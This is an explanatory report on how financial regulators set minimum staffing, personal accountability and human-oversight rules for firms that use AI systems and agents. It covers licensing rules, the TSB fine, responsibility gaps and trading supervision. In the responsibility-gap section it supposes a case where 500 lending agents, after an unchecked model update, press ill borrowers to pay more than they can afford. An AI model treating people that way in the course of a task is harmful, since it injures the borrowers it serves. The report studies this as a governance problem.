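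Luxembourg's regulator requires a fund manager to have at least three full-time employees under circular 18/698 (CSSF (2018)), which still applies. The three must live in Luxembourg or the neighbouring regions of Belgium, France and Germany, according to Lexgo's *New CSSF circular on AIFMs UCITS ManCos*. They can include the conducting officers, normally two, who are the senior managers running the company from day to day. A manager with less than €1.5bn of assets may share each conducting officer with one other manager, according to Osborne Clarke, but must still have three full-time employees. Sharing officers is hard to reconcile with the new directive, since a shared officer can hardly work full-time for both companies.

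The board's composition can raise the Luxembourg total. Employees may not form a majority of the board without a good justification, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Luxembourg investment fund managers*, so a board of three can ordinarily include only one employee. The smallest ordinary manager therefore has five people: three full-time staff, one of whom is also a director, and two outside directors.

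In Singapore, the minimum depends on a fund manager's clients. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects a manager that serves only institutions and wealthy investors to have at least two professionals who live in Singapore and have five years of relevant experience. A manager of retail funds needs three, plus an independent compliance function. The chief executive and executive directors count towards the minimum, so a hedge fund's two founders can be its only professional staff.

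### Advisers

Licences require the fewest people at firms that give advice or manage portfolios without holding clients' assets. An investment adviser registered with the SEC must write compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The SEC's rule sets no minimum number of people and does not prevent the owner from being the compliance officer, so one person can lawfully run an American robo-adviser. A robo-adviser that gives advice only through an interactive website can register with the SEC however small it is.

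The compliance review in such a firm is not independent, because the owner reviews his or her own conduct. The SEC can still examine the firm, and a separate custodian usually holds the clients' money. A broker or bank has more opportunity to misuse clients' assets, which helps explain why it needs more people.

UK financial advisers can also operate alone, as sole traders or through a company with one director. In Australia, a licensed firm must have "responsible managers", people with the knowledge and experience to direct its financial services. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) judges how many the firm needs based on its size and complexity. If the firm depends heavily on one person, ASIC may name that person in the licence and require the firm to report their departure promptly.

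In Australia, a firm that gives digital advice to retail clients needs at least one responsible manager who meets the training and competence standards for human advisers. ASIC also expects someone in the firm to understand the algorithms and someone with suitable qualifications to review the advice. One person could do all of this, but would need both a financial adviser's qualifications and a good understanding of the software. Many founders of automated firms understand the software but lack the qualifications, so they need a colleague who has them.

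### The reasons for requiring two people

Lawyers call the two-person rule the "four eyes" principle because each person sees the other's decisions and can object. The rule also keeps the firm running when one person is absent and makes fraud harder.

Absence is the simplest of these problems. If a director is away or ill for 30 of the 250 working days in a year, a firm with one director has nobody in charge on those days. With two such directors whose absences are unrelated, both would be away on only about four days, or fewer if they coordinate their holidays. The second director matters even more if the first dies or resigns, because the firm still has someone who can appoint a successor, give instructions to its bank and deal with the regulator.

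FINRA allows a registered representative with at least 18 months' experience in the previous five years to act as a principal for 120 days before passing the principal examination. This gives a broker that loses a principal some time to find a successor, but a broker whose remaining staff are all AI agents has nobody to promote.

Mutual challenge is harder to measure. If each director overlooks one bad decision in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad decision in 25 gets past both. But their mistakes are often related, since directors may share a background, rely on the same data or defer to the founder. A husband and wife who each own half the firm satisfy a two-person rule, as do a founder and a junior employee with a director's title, but the second person may catch few errors that the first missed.

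A second person also makes fraud harder, because a thief must either deceive a colleague or recruit one. This only works if the colleague can see the relevant records. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down Barings Bank in 1995 with losses of more than £800m. Barings had far more than two directors, but Leeson ran both trading and settlement in his office, so he could hide his losses in the records.

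The two-person rule is therefore a crude safeguard, but a regulator can check it in a few minutes, whereas finding out whether two directors challenge each other may take weeks.

### Whether an AI system could be the second person

Existing law does not allow an AI to fill the required positions. The EU's fund directive specifies natural persons. Article 13 of the EU's banking directive, *Directive 2013/36/EU*, refers only to "persons", but software is not a legal person of any kind, and the directive elsewhere defines a bank's senior management as natural persons. In the US, an AI model could probably pass FINRA's examination for principals, but it could not register as one. It also could not be a director of a national bank, because directors must be US citizens and swear an oath before a notary.

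A legislature could change these rules, so it matters whether an AI system could perform the second person's function. Suppose an investment firm has one human director and an AI system that reviews the director's decisions.

The AI system would be most useful when the director was absent. If the director were in hospital, it could watch the firm's positions, close risky trades, pay routine bills and answer clients. Most firms could run this way for a few days, and a simple one for much longer. But the system could not sign a new contract in its own name or take responsibility for a decision the director had not foreseen. If the director died, someone would still have to take control of the company. A one-person firm could solve this by naming a human substitute in advance and having the AI system keep the business stable until the substitute arrived. That would be a fairly convincing version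 of the "alternative arrangements" in MiFID II.

An AI system might also be better than many human directors at finding mistakes. It can read every contract and check every trade, and it has no salary to lose by disagreeing with the founder. But the founder chooses the system, writes its instructions, decides what data it receives and can switch it off. A human director who objects can refuse to sign, resign or go to the regulator, and risks a ban for staying silent.

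If the model that checks the trades is a copy of the one that proposes them, it may well make the same mistakes, and the share of bad decisions that get through would then stay close to one in five instead of falling to one in 25. A model from a different developer would probably help, but the two could still share some errors because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Fraud is the hardest case for a firm with one director. The firm could require the AI system to approve every large payment, so that the director could not send money alone. But a director who can change the system's settings effectively controls both approvals. The firm could give control of the settings to its bank or custodian, which would refuse any change the director made alone. This would be a safeguard, but it would rely on people at another company to do the second director's job.

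The AI system could therefore do much of the second person's work, but it would not replace that person's independence. Regulators could reasonably accept such a system as part of the case for allowing a one-person firm that holds no client money. That case is much weaker for a bank, where a dishonest director could take depositors' savings.

### Time, competence and resources

A firm with the minimum number of people can still fail to get a licence. Supervisors also ask whether those people have enough time, knowledge of the business and support.

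An EU fund manager applying for authorisation must state how much time each senior person gives to each responsibility, and describe the staff and technology that support them. These details can reveal a shortage of staff time that a headcount would miss. Irish guidance divides the running of a fund management company into six functions, including investment, risk, compliance and distribution. If each function needs 15 hours a week, the total is 90 hours, which is too much for two people working 40 hours each but manageable for three. Automation may reduce the hours needed, and the firm can demonstrate this in its application.

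Rules on part-time work differ even within one country. Ireland no longer generally expects senior executives at financial firms to work full-time, according to Mondaq's *Fitness & Probity feedback statement to CP160 and updated F&P Guidance*, though firms must be able to explain part-time arrangements. Fund managers that need two full-time people under the EU directive still need them. Luxembourg limits how many other posts a fund manager's directors and conducting officers may hold and makes them list their outside work.

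Competence rules can exclude the people an automated firm is most likely to have. The senior people at an EU fund manager must have experience relevant to the funds' investment strategies. A machine learning researcher who built a system for trading corporate bonds but has never otherwise worked with them might not count as one of the two required senior people. American principals must pass examinations, and anyone who fails must wait at least 15 days to try again. FINRA shortened these waiting periods in 2026 but did not change the number of principals required.

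Resources must also grow with the business. The 2024 directive describes two people as a statutory minimum and says a larger or more complex manager may need more. The Irish regulator wrote in 2020 that its minimum of three was "only relevant to the smallest and simplest of entities".

Irish firms can end up well above the minimum. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Follow up on thematic review of fund management companies* (2022) found that the average company had 10 full-time equivalents in its main management functions and their support staff, up from 3.2 in 2019. Companies in the regulator's middle categories for potential harm averaged about 23.

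Part of the increase came from small companies disappearing, which raises the average even if the remaining companies hire nobody. The number of fund management companies in the Central Bank's surveys fell from 358 to 148 over the same period, and the number of funds that managed themselves fell by 90%. Most of those funds moved their business to larger management companies, and the regulator acknowledged that the cost of extra staff may have influenced them. But the ten largest companies also roughly tripled the resources in their management functions, so some of the increase evidently came from hiring.

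A minimum of three people can therefore make a small firm uneconomic to run, as it apparently did for many of the smallest Irish funds with their own management companies. An automated manager would face the same problem if it had enough work for only one person but had to pay three.

The Central Bank returned to the subject in its *Review of delegation in the Irish funds sector* (2026), when Ireland had 121 authorised fund management companies. The review found that most were well run, but some designated managers were too junior or held too many roles. Simmons & Simmons' *Central Bank of Ireland reviews delegation in the funds sector* reports that the regulator is now reviewing its governance rules for the whole sector and may extend Ireland's personal accountability regime to fund managers.

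## Named individuals who answer for automated systems

Licensing rules set how many people a firm must name, while personal accountability rules set what those people answer for and the consequences they face if they do the job badly. The UK's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other licensed financial firms by the end of 2019. Parliament wanted it because regulators had punished very few senior bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. An executive could plausibly say a failure had happened in someone else's area, because often no document showed whose area it was.

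The regime does not limit how many systems one manager may be responsible for, so the staffing question is how much automated business one person can credibly answer for.

### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Consider again the automated lender with six employees.

The lender, like every firm, must first divide a list of responsibilities set by the regulators among its senior managers. The list includes the firm's defences against financial crime. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that banks and the largest investment firms must also put a senior manager in charge of every part of the business. The regulators have told MPs that firms do not need a new senior manager post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this will leave many firms looking to the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, to take responsibility for AI. A small lender does not need that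 post, so its chief executive would probably answer for the lending model.

The lender then writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and updates it whenever the job changes significantly. If the statement covers "consumer lending, including automated credit decisions", the manager cannot later argue that the model was the software supplier's responsibility.

Next, the lender asks the regulator to approve each person. The regulator considers the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and may interview them. Someone who has built excellent credit models but has never dealt with a borrower in difficulty might have trouble getting approved.

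If the lender later breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager only by showing that the firm committed the breach, that the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which it occurred, and that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. A manager who took those steps can therefore avoid a penalty even if the failure was serious. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016.

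The conduct rules also require a senior manager to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegate effectively. Software is not a person, so giving work to an AI agent is probably not delegation in this sense. It is closer to running equipment, which a separate rule requires the manager to control. If something goes wrong, the manager cannot share the blame with an agent as they could with a human deputy.

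A manager who fails the test may receive a fine, a public censure, a suspension or a ban from the industry. The employer is not allowed to pay an FCA fine for the manager. A senior banker whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

The firm must certify each year that a second group of staff, who do not need the regulator's approval, are fit for their jobs. This group includes people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, so a trading firm can have several people with personal duties for its software even if only one senior manager answers for it.

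### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The bank did not return to normal until December, and it paid customers £32.7m in redress, according to the Bank of England. Regulators fined TSB £48.65m in 2022. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620.

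According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with its main supplier, SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. SABIS was building the platform and would run it, with help from other suppliers.

On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it felt confident about the migration, although some tests were still unfinished. Three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready, and the fourth did so five days later. All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' statements. On 17 April, he told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied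 he could rely on its confirmation. The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

TSB had moved a few services to the new platform early, and the problems each move caused were a warning. The PRA found that Abarca should have made sure the bank formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work.

The PRA fined him for accepting the supplier's assurance without enough evidence, not simply because the platform failed. It said that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The direct causes of the failure were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, which a chief information officer does not normally handle in person.

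The PRA based the fine on his income of £777,357 in the tax year before the breach ended. It took 15% of that, or £116,600, then deducted 30% because he settled early, which left a fine of about 10.5% of one year's income. O'Connor, writing for the legal publisher i-law, called the case a relatively rare example of action against an individual under the regime. The expected fine alone might not worry a manager much, but the damage to a career is probably a bigger deterrent.

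An automated lender that buys a credit model is in much the same position as TSB. The supplier may state in a letter that the model has passed its tests. The responsible manager should find out which tests are complete, who ran them and what failed, and ask again after each update or incident. The PRA accepted that Abarca's team could have obtained the assurance for him, but a manager in a firm of six may have no team to do so.

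Before joining TSB, Abarca was chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. He must have known the supplier far better than most customers know theirs, but he could not tell from that whether the tests were finished.

### Where the regime comes under pressure

At TSB, people met and decided to go ahead, so the PRA could examine what each of them knew that day. When an AI system makes thousands of decisions without a person, there is no such meeting to examine. Mills therefore assesses the regime separately at each of his five levels of autonomy.

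Mills finds that accountability is clear at levels 1 to 3, although at level 3 the person may have to challenge the AI's recommendations effectively. Oversight becomes harder at level 4, where a person approves what the AI has prepared. At level 5, where a person only monitors, he expects firms to struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control. He marks level 5 as the regime's first pressure point in his table, but in the text he treats levels 4 and 5 together as an emerging pressure point.

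The problem at level 5 is that the person named in the statement of responsibilities may be unable to show that he or she was in control. Suppose the lender's chief executive approves a model in January after thorough tests. Borrowers' circumstances change, and by June the model is lending to people who cannot repay. If a person had approved each loan, the firm could show who had read what, but with a monitored system the chief executive has to point to the limits on the model, the measurements the firm took after January and what anyone did in response.

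Opaque models and long supply chains make it harder for a named individual to answer for an automated system. A lending decision may pass through the lender's own software, a model from an AI company and a fraud check from another supplier. The chief executive answers for all of it but may be unable to find out which part caused an error.

None of the firms that took part in the review argued for a different model of accountability. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* reports a similar view from 2023, when respondents to a consultation told regulators that existing governance structures and the Senior Managers Regime were enough to deal with AI risks. The firms' views are good evidence for the lower levels of autonomy but weak evidence for level 5, because few of the firms have operated at that level.

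Mills also gives a reason to keep individuals accountable. A firm racing to adopt AI might budget for fines as a cost of growth, but setting money aside would not protect a manager from a ban.

### What the FCA has told senior managers

Lawyers and MPs asked for more detail well before Mills reported. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have before they can defend themselves over harm that AI causes. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that legal experts made similar requests that month, fearing that gaps in the rules could leave managers liable for AI failings.

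The FCA agreed to publish examples but not new rules. In June it repeated that it would not introduce regulations for AI and would rely on the Senior Managers Regime and other existing rules, as FOW (2026) reported. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, told the Mills Review that some of its members would welcome worked scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

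On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins article on LawFuel. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The Abarca case suggests that managers could be held personally accountable for such overreliance.

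In a speech on the same day, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, confirmed that the FCA was building the Mills Review's recommendations into its current work and becoming an "agentic regulator". According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, this means using AI to automate more of its supervision and to step in sooner when it sees a problem. Mills had recommended that the FCA stop at level 4 in its own work, so that human supervisors still make the key decisions. Faster supervision may mean more questions for someone at a very small firm to answer.

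David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October publication "shines little light on regulatory expectations". He has a point, because examples let a firm compare itself with others but do not tell a manager how much checking is enough. The FCA has a reasonable answer, which is that the right amount depends on the firm and that a fixed standard for AI would soon be out of date.

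Uncertainty about the standard affects staffing. A chief executive who is unsure whether monthly sampling of loan decisions counts as reasonable may hire two reviewers to be safe, or refuse to let the system run without approvals. Enforcement would eventually clarify some of what counts as reasonable. Lawyers expect more enforcement after the FCA found AI failings at over 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

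The FCA published its page on AI agents six days after Rundle's article. The page reminds senior managers that they keep their obligations, so they cannot argue that using agents relieves them of those obligations, but it still does not specify how many agents a manager can reasonably oversee.

### Changes to the regime

The government is trying to make the regime cheaper. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed removing the annual certification rules from legislation, so that regulators could replace them with something lighter, and letting regulators drop advance approval for some senior posts. At the same time, the regulators proposed relaxing the rule on temporary cover, which allowed a person without approval to fill a senior manager's post for up to 12 weeks after an unexpected departure. Under the proposal, the firm would only have to apply for a successor's approval within those 12 weeks.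 A two-person firm would benefit more than a large bank because it has nobody else with approval to take over.

The Treasury has also consulted on bringing appointed representatives into the regime, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Appointed representatives are businesses that carry on regulated activities under another firm's licence. The change would make it harder for an automated start-up to use another firm's licence without naming an accountable person of its own.

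These proposals would make it easier to appoint and replace senior managers, but they would all keep the reasonable steps test. What those managers must do about an AI system would stay largely the same.

### Accountability in other countries

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is the closest to the UK's. It has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension fund trustees since March 2025. Each firm must register its "accountable persons", who must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches in their areas. Managing information technology is one of the listed responsibilities. The firm must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus for four years, unless the bonus is small, and must reduce it if the person fails in these duties. A manager can therefore lose money without a regulator bringing a case. The regime does not cover ordinary brokers and fund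 managers.

Hong Kong's rule on managers in charge of core functions lets one person hold several of the posts, so a firm may need fewer managers than there are posts. The Securities and Futures Commission does not approve all of these managers in advance, but it can discipline anyone involved in managing a licensed firm, with fines of up to HK$10m or three times the profit from the misconduct, whichever is higher.

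Singapore relies on guidelines, which have applied since September 2021. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and to make clear what each one does. It does not ordinarily expect a firm with fewer than 50 staff to follow the detailed guidance, although the firm should still achieve the same outcomes. An automated lender with 20 employees could fall below this threshold and still have a million customers, so a small staff no longer reliably means a small business.

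The United States has no general equivalent. Its regulators more often penalise the firm, and they pursue individuals mainly for their own misconduct or for failing to supervise others who commit it. The SEC accused the hedge fund manager Steven Cohen of failing to supervise an employee who had traded on inside information about a drug trial. Cohen settled in 2016 and could not supervise a fund with outside investors until 2018. Banking regulators can be harsher. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5m over the bank's sales practices.

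The SEC's usual charge against supervisors, failing to supervise "another person" who breaks the rules, does not fit AI agents well because an agent is not a person. If an agent placed manipulative trades that no human intended, there might be no wrongdoer whom the supervisor had failed to supervise. The SEC could still penalise the firm. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm about $460m in 45 minutes. The SEC fined the company $12m and charged no individual.

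Under the UK approach, an investigator starts with the person responsible for the software and asks what they did to prevent the failure. The US approach may lead to similar precautions, since American executives also lose their jobs after disasters. But the UK approach gives a firm more reason to employ someone who can explain the software, because that person will have to defend it.

### Whether accountability sets a staffing floor

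The case for requiring a minimum number of accountable staff is that sanctions are meant to prevent harm, and punishing a manager does so only if the manager could have changed the outcome. To change it, the manager must know enough about the system to notice trouble and act. One person can understand only so many systems that well, so a firm that runs more of them needs more accountable people.

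The threat of sanctions can work on a manager who never sees an individual loan, because he or she can affect thousands of decisions in advance by setting a lending limit, delaying a launch or rejecting a supplier. But threatening sanctions against someone who has no power over a system will not make it safer, and sensible candidates will refuse such a job or ask for a lot of money.

It is easy to overestimate how much the manager needs to know. The chief executive of HSBC answers for the work of the bank's entire staff and knows very few of their decisions, yet one chief executive is considered enough. But the chief executive relies on layers of managers who know their own areas, can object to instructions and may lose their jobs for hiding a problem. A founder who replaces those managers with agents loses their knowledge and their fear of punishment, and must obtain the knowledge in some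 other way.

How much a manager has to know depends more on the number of different designs than on the number of agents. If 500 agents are copies of one system with the same instructions and permissions, a manager who understands one of them understands most of what matters about the rest. Agents with different tasks and permissions take more work to follow. Suppose that keeping up with the tests, incidents and changes for each design takes four hours a month. One manager could cover five designs in 20 hours a month alongside other work, but 500 designs would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 13 people's full working time.

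The argument supports a minimum number of people who understand the systems, but those 13 people do not all have to be senior managers accountable to the regulator. One senior manager could answer for all 500 designs and employ 12 specialists, much as Abarca could have relied on his team. Adding more senior managers can weaken accountability if each assumes that another is doing the checking.

Software could also do some of those specialists' work. Mills suggests that assurance tools, which test a system before release and keep checking it afterwards, could help senior managers take reasonable steps. If a tool cut the monthly work on each design from four hours to half an hour, the 500 designs would need fewer than two people instead of 13.

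This reply is strong, but the manager must also know whether the tool works. If the 500 agents produced ten serious faults a month and the tool caught 95% of them, it would miss one every two months. The manager would learn of these misses only if someone checked a sample independently of the tool. SABIS's letter to TSB also offered assurance, and Abarca's mistake was to rely on it without testing it. A tool from the company that supplies the agents is especially suspect, because it may miss the same things they do.

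Assurance tools can therefore greatly reduce the number of people needed, but not to zero. A firm with one line of business and a handful of designs probably needs one accountable person who understands the systems and has the power to stop them. That person can often be one of the two or three the licence already requires. A firm needs more such people when it adds different kinds of business, because few people can judge both mortgage lending and derivatives trading well enough to defend them to a regulator.

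### Responsibility gaps and one manager with 500 agents

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it was built. Matthias concluded that in some cases nobody can fairly be blamed, and called this the responsibility gap.

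Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Mills cites. There may be nobody who deserves blame for harm the system causes. The people involved may be unable to explain the system's actions to those affected. Officials and organisations may be unable to explain those actions to the public. And the people who build and use the system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the means to do so.

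Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in a confusing situation.

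In a hypothetical case, one senior manager at a lender answers for 500 AI agents that negotiate repayments with borrowers in arrears. Each agent handles 200 conversations a day, for a total of 100,000. The company that supplies the underlying model updates it on a Friday night. Over the weekend, in 2% of conversations, the agents press borrowers who are ill to pay more than they can afford, mistreating about 4,000 people by Monday morning.

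Suppose first that the manager had let the supplier's updates take effect without testing them. The manager could not have predicted what the agents would say, so Matthias's conditions for blame seem not to be met. But the reasonable steps test does not require the manager to have foreseen the particular behaviour. Anyone running 500 agents should know that an update can change how they act, and the manager could have tried it on ten of them first. The regulator would therefore have a good case, and there is no gap in responsibility.

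Now suppose the manager had tested the update, capped the repayments an agent could request and set an alarm for unusual conversations, but none of these measures stopped the fault. The manager has probably taken reasonable steps and will face no penalty. Nobody deserves much blame, so Matthias's gap does exist here, at least inside the lender. The gap is fairly tolerable, because the lender must still compensate the borrowers and may still face a fine from the regulator. The legal result is the same when a well-supervised human employee does something nobody expected.

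The lack of an explanation may bother the borrowers more. If the manager cannot explain why the agent demanded the money, a second manager probably cannot either. Good records of each agent's inputs and actions would help more than extra staff, although the firm would still need enough people to read them.

In a third version, the manager had asked for time to test updates, and the founder had refused. The manager could not delay an update or switch off the agents without the founder's consent, and had no staff to read the conversations. A fine on the manager alone would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone. It would also do little to protect future borrowers, because the founder would still control the agents.

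The regulator can try to avoid this by asking who could stop the agents and who refused the money for testing. If the founder is the chief executive, the founder is also a senior manager and must answer for that refusal. The manager who was denied the money is still at some risk, because the regulator may say that a reasonable person would not have kept the job on those terms. A candidate for such a post should therefore insist on the power to stop the agents and enough help to understand them, and turn the job down if the firm will not agree.

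## Rules that require a person to supervise trading, advice and customer decisions

A senior manager who answers for an automated system can usually choose how closely people watch it. Some rules remove part of that choice by requiring a person to do a particular task, such as monitoring a trading algorithm or reconsidering a refused loan. All of this goes by the name of "human oversight", but the rules impose three different duties:

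- Approval: a person must agree before an action takes effect.
- Supervision: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it or checks a selection of its results.
- Availability: the system decides alone, but a customer who asks for a person must get one.

Rules that require a person to approve decisions put a human in the loop, and rules that require a person to supervise them put a human on the loop. Rules that only require a person to be available do neither, because a person might look at a decision only if the customer objects.

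Requiring a person to approve each decision takes the most staff. A lender that refuses 3,000 loan applications a day needs about 21 people if someone must spend three minutes approving each refusal. It needs four or five if people review refusals only on request, 2% of refused applicants ask, and each review takes half an hour. Reading a daily sample of 100 refusals to check that the model is working properly takes one person five hours.

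As with licensing, some of the rules are binding and others are only a regulator's expectations, which a firm may depart from if it can give an examiner a good reason.

| Rule | What a person must do | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK algorithmic trading standards | Authorise new algorithms; monitor trading in real time | Approval of algorithms, supervision of trading | Binding |
| ESMA briefing on algorithmic trading | Review trading limits before anyone changes them | Supervision | Expectation |
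| US market access rule | Receive trade reports; certify the controls every year | Supervision | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Review the broker's business according to risk | Supervision | Binding |
| FINRA rules on retail communications and options accounts | Approve each one before use | Approval | Binding |
| FINRA reports on AI agents | Consider where agents need human involvement | Firm's choice | Expectation |
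| GDPR article 22 (EU) and its UK replacement | Review an automated decision on request | Availability | Binding |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explain and review a credit decision on request | Availability | Binding since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Oversee systems that score individuals' credit | Supervision | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Consumer Duty | Help customers whose needs software cannot meet | Availability, in practice | Binding, but names no human role |
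| UK rules on suspicious activity reports | Decide whether to report | Approval | Binding |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Intervene in decisions to accept or refuse customers | Approval or supervision | Binding from 10 July 2027 |
| US model risk guidance | Test and challenge the bank's models | Supervision | Expectation |

### Trading

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a person to approve each order that an algorithm sends. The EU's standards are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the UK kept after Brexit and publishes under the heading *General organisational requirements*. A trading firm must employ "a sufficient number of staff" who understand its algorithms, strategies, testing and legal obligations. The regulation sets no specific number, but it requires a person to be involved at several points.

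A person designated by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update of an algorithm that executes orders. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge of it and a risk control function that does not report to the trader must both monitor it in real time. If the algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also set automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. It may send an order that these limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it.

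The monitoring rule has the largest effect on headcount because it requires two people on duty whenever the firm is sending orders. The London Stock Exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, so filling both posts takes about 4,300 hours a year. If each employee works 1,700 hours a year, the firm needs the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. A firm that trades futures for 23 hours a day would need about seven.

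The regulation does not forbid monitors to do other work at the same time, so a small firm does not need staff who only monitor. A researcher and a risk officer could both monitor the algorithms from their desks and rely on alerts, which the system must generate within five seconds of a problem. But a firm with only the two people its licence requires would have to stop trading whenever either was away, unless it arranged cover. The risk monitor may work for another company.

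The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Software could trigger this, probably faster than a person, but the firm would still need people who can be reached. Compliance staff must always be in contact with someone who can use the function, unless they have direct access to it themselves, and regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people monitoring the trading.

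A firm that has a trader approve each order still needs both monitors if a computer set the order's price, timing or quantity. Some firms have tried to use human approval to escape these rules. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention", so a firm whose trader clicks to release each order might argue that it falls outside the definition. ESMA rejected this argument in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which classifies such trading as algorithmic.

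The briefing is not binding, but it shows what national regulators are likely to look for. ESMA expects a firm to have "hard blocks" (limits that no trader can override alone) and to involve risk and compliance staff in any change to them. If another company manages the firm's risk, someone inside the firm should still help set the limits.

Machine learning makes the authorisation rule harder to apply. ESMA lists retraining a model among the changes after which a firm should consider testing it again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm retrained a model after every trading day and treated each retraining as a substantial update, a person would have to authorise about 250 updates a year for that model alone. The firm could instead set a limit in advance on how far the model's behaviour may shift overnight, and seek authorisation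 only when a shift exceeds it. This seems consistent with the regulation, although the firm would have to show that its measure of behaviour detects the changes that matter.

The UK left these duties in place in 2025 and concentrated on how firms meet them. That August, the FCA published a review of the controls at firms that trade their own money. The FCA introduced no new rules in the review but told firms to expect continued scrutiny, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the FCA has since proposed moving some related EU-era standards, mainly for trading venues, into its own handbook. The FCA expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

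In the United States, rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to their clients. The broker's systems must automatically block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. "Surveillance personnel" must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the SEC adopted the rule, requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. The broker must keep a record of each review, according to the rule text in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*.

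The SEC used this rule against Knight Capital after its software failure. The rule does not call for a second, independent monitor during trading hours, so the American standard requires fewer people on duty than the European one. It relies more on automatic limits and on a statement about them that the chief executive must sign.

### Brokers and advisers in the United States

FINRA's general supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires a broker to supervise each "associated person" and to assign each registered person to a supervisor. An AI agent is neither, so the broker does not have to assign it a supervisor. But the broker must designate a principal to supervise each type of business it conducts, and that business includes the agent's trades.

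The rule also requires a principal to review "all transactions" and record the review in writing, but its commentary lets the broker use a risk-based system instead of having a principal approve every trade. If an automated broker carries out a million trades a day, software can pick out the few hundred most likely to break a rule, and a principal can concentrate on those. The selection has to be good, because otherwise the principal could review 200 harmless trades and miss a manipulative one that the software didn't flag.

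Principals must also review correspondence with customers. They may delegate some of this work to unregistered people, but they remain responsible for it. FINRA specifies that merely opening a message is not enough, so a principal can't satisfy the rule by scrolling through chatbot conversations. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the broker took over a significant problem.

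Supervisors normally may not supervise their own activities. The rule makes an exception where a broker's size or the supervisor's seniority makes compliance impossible, as in a one-person firm, but the broker must document why the exception applies and how its supervision still works. Without this exception, one-person brokers could not operate lawfully, even though the registration rules allow them.

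A few FINRA rules do require approval. A principal must approve most retail communications before the broker uses them. These are written messages sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, so a standard email about a new fund usually needs approval. A chatbot's answer to one customer normally counts as correspondence, which the broker may review afterwards, so an automated broker can send 10,000 different messages without prior approval. If the chatbot gives many customers essentially the same answer, however, those answers could count as retail communications that needed approval first.

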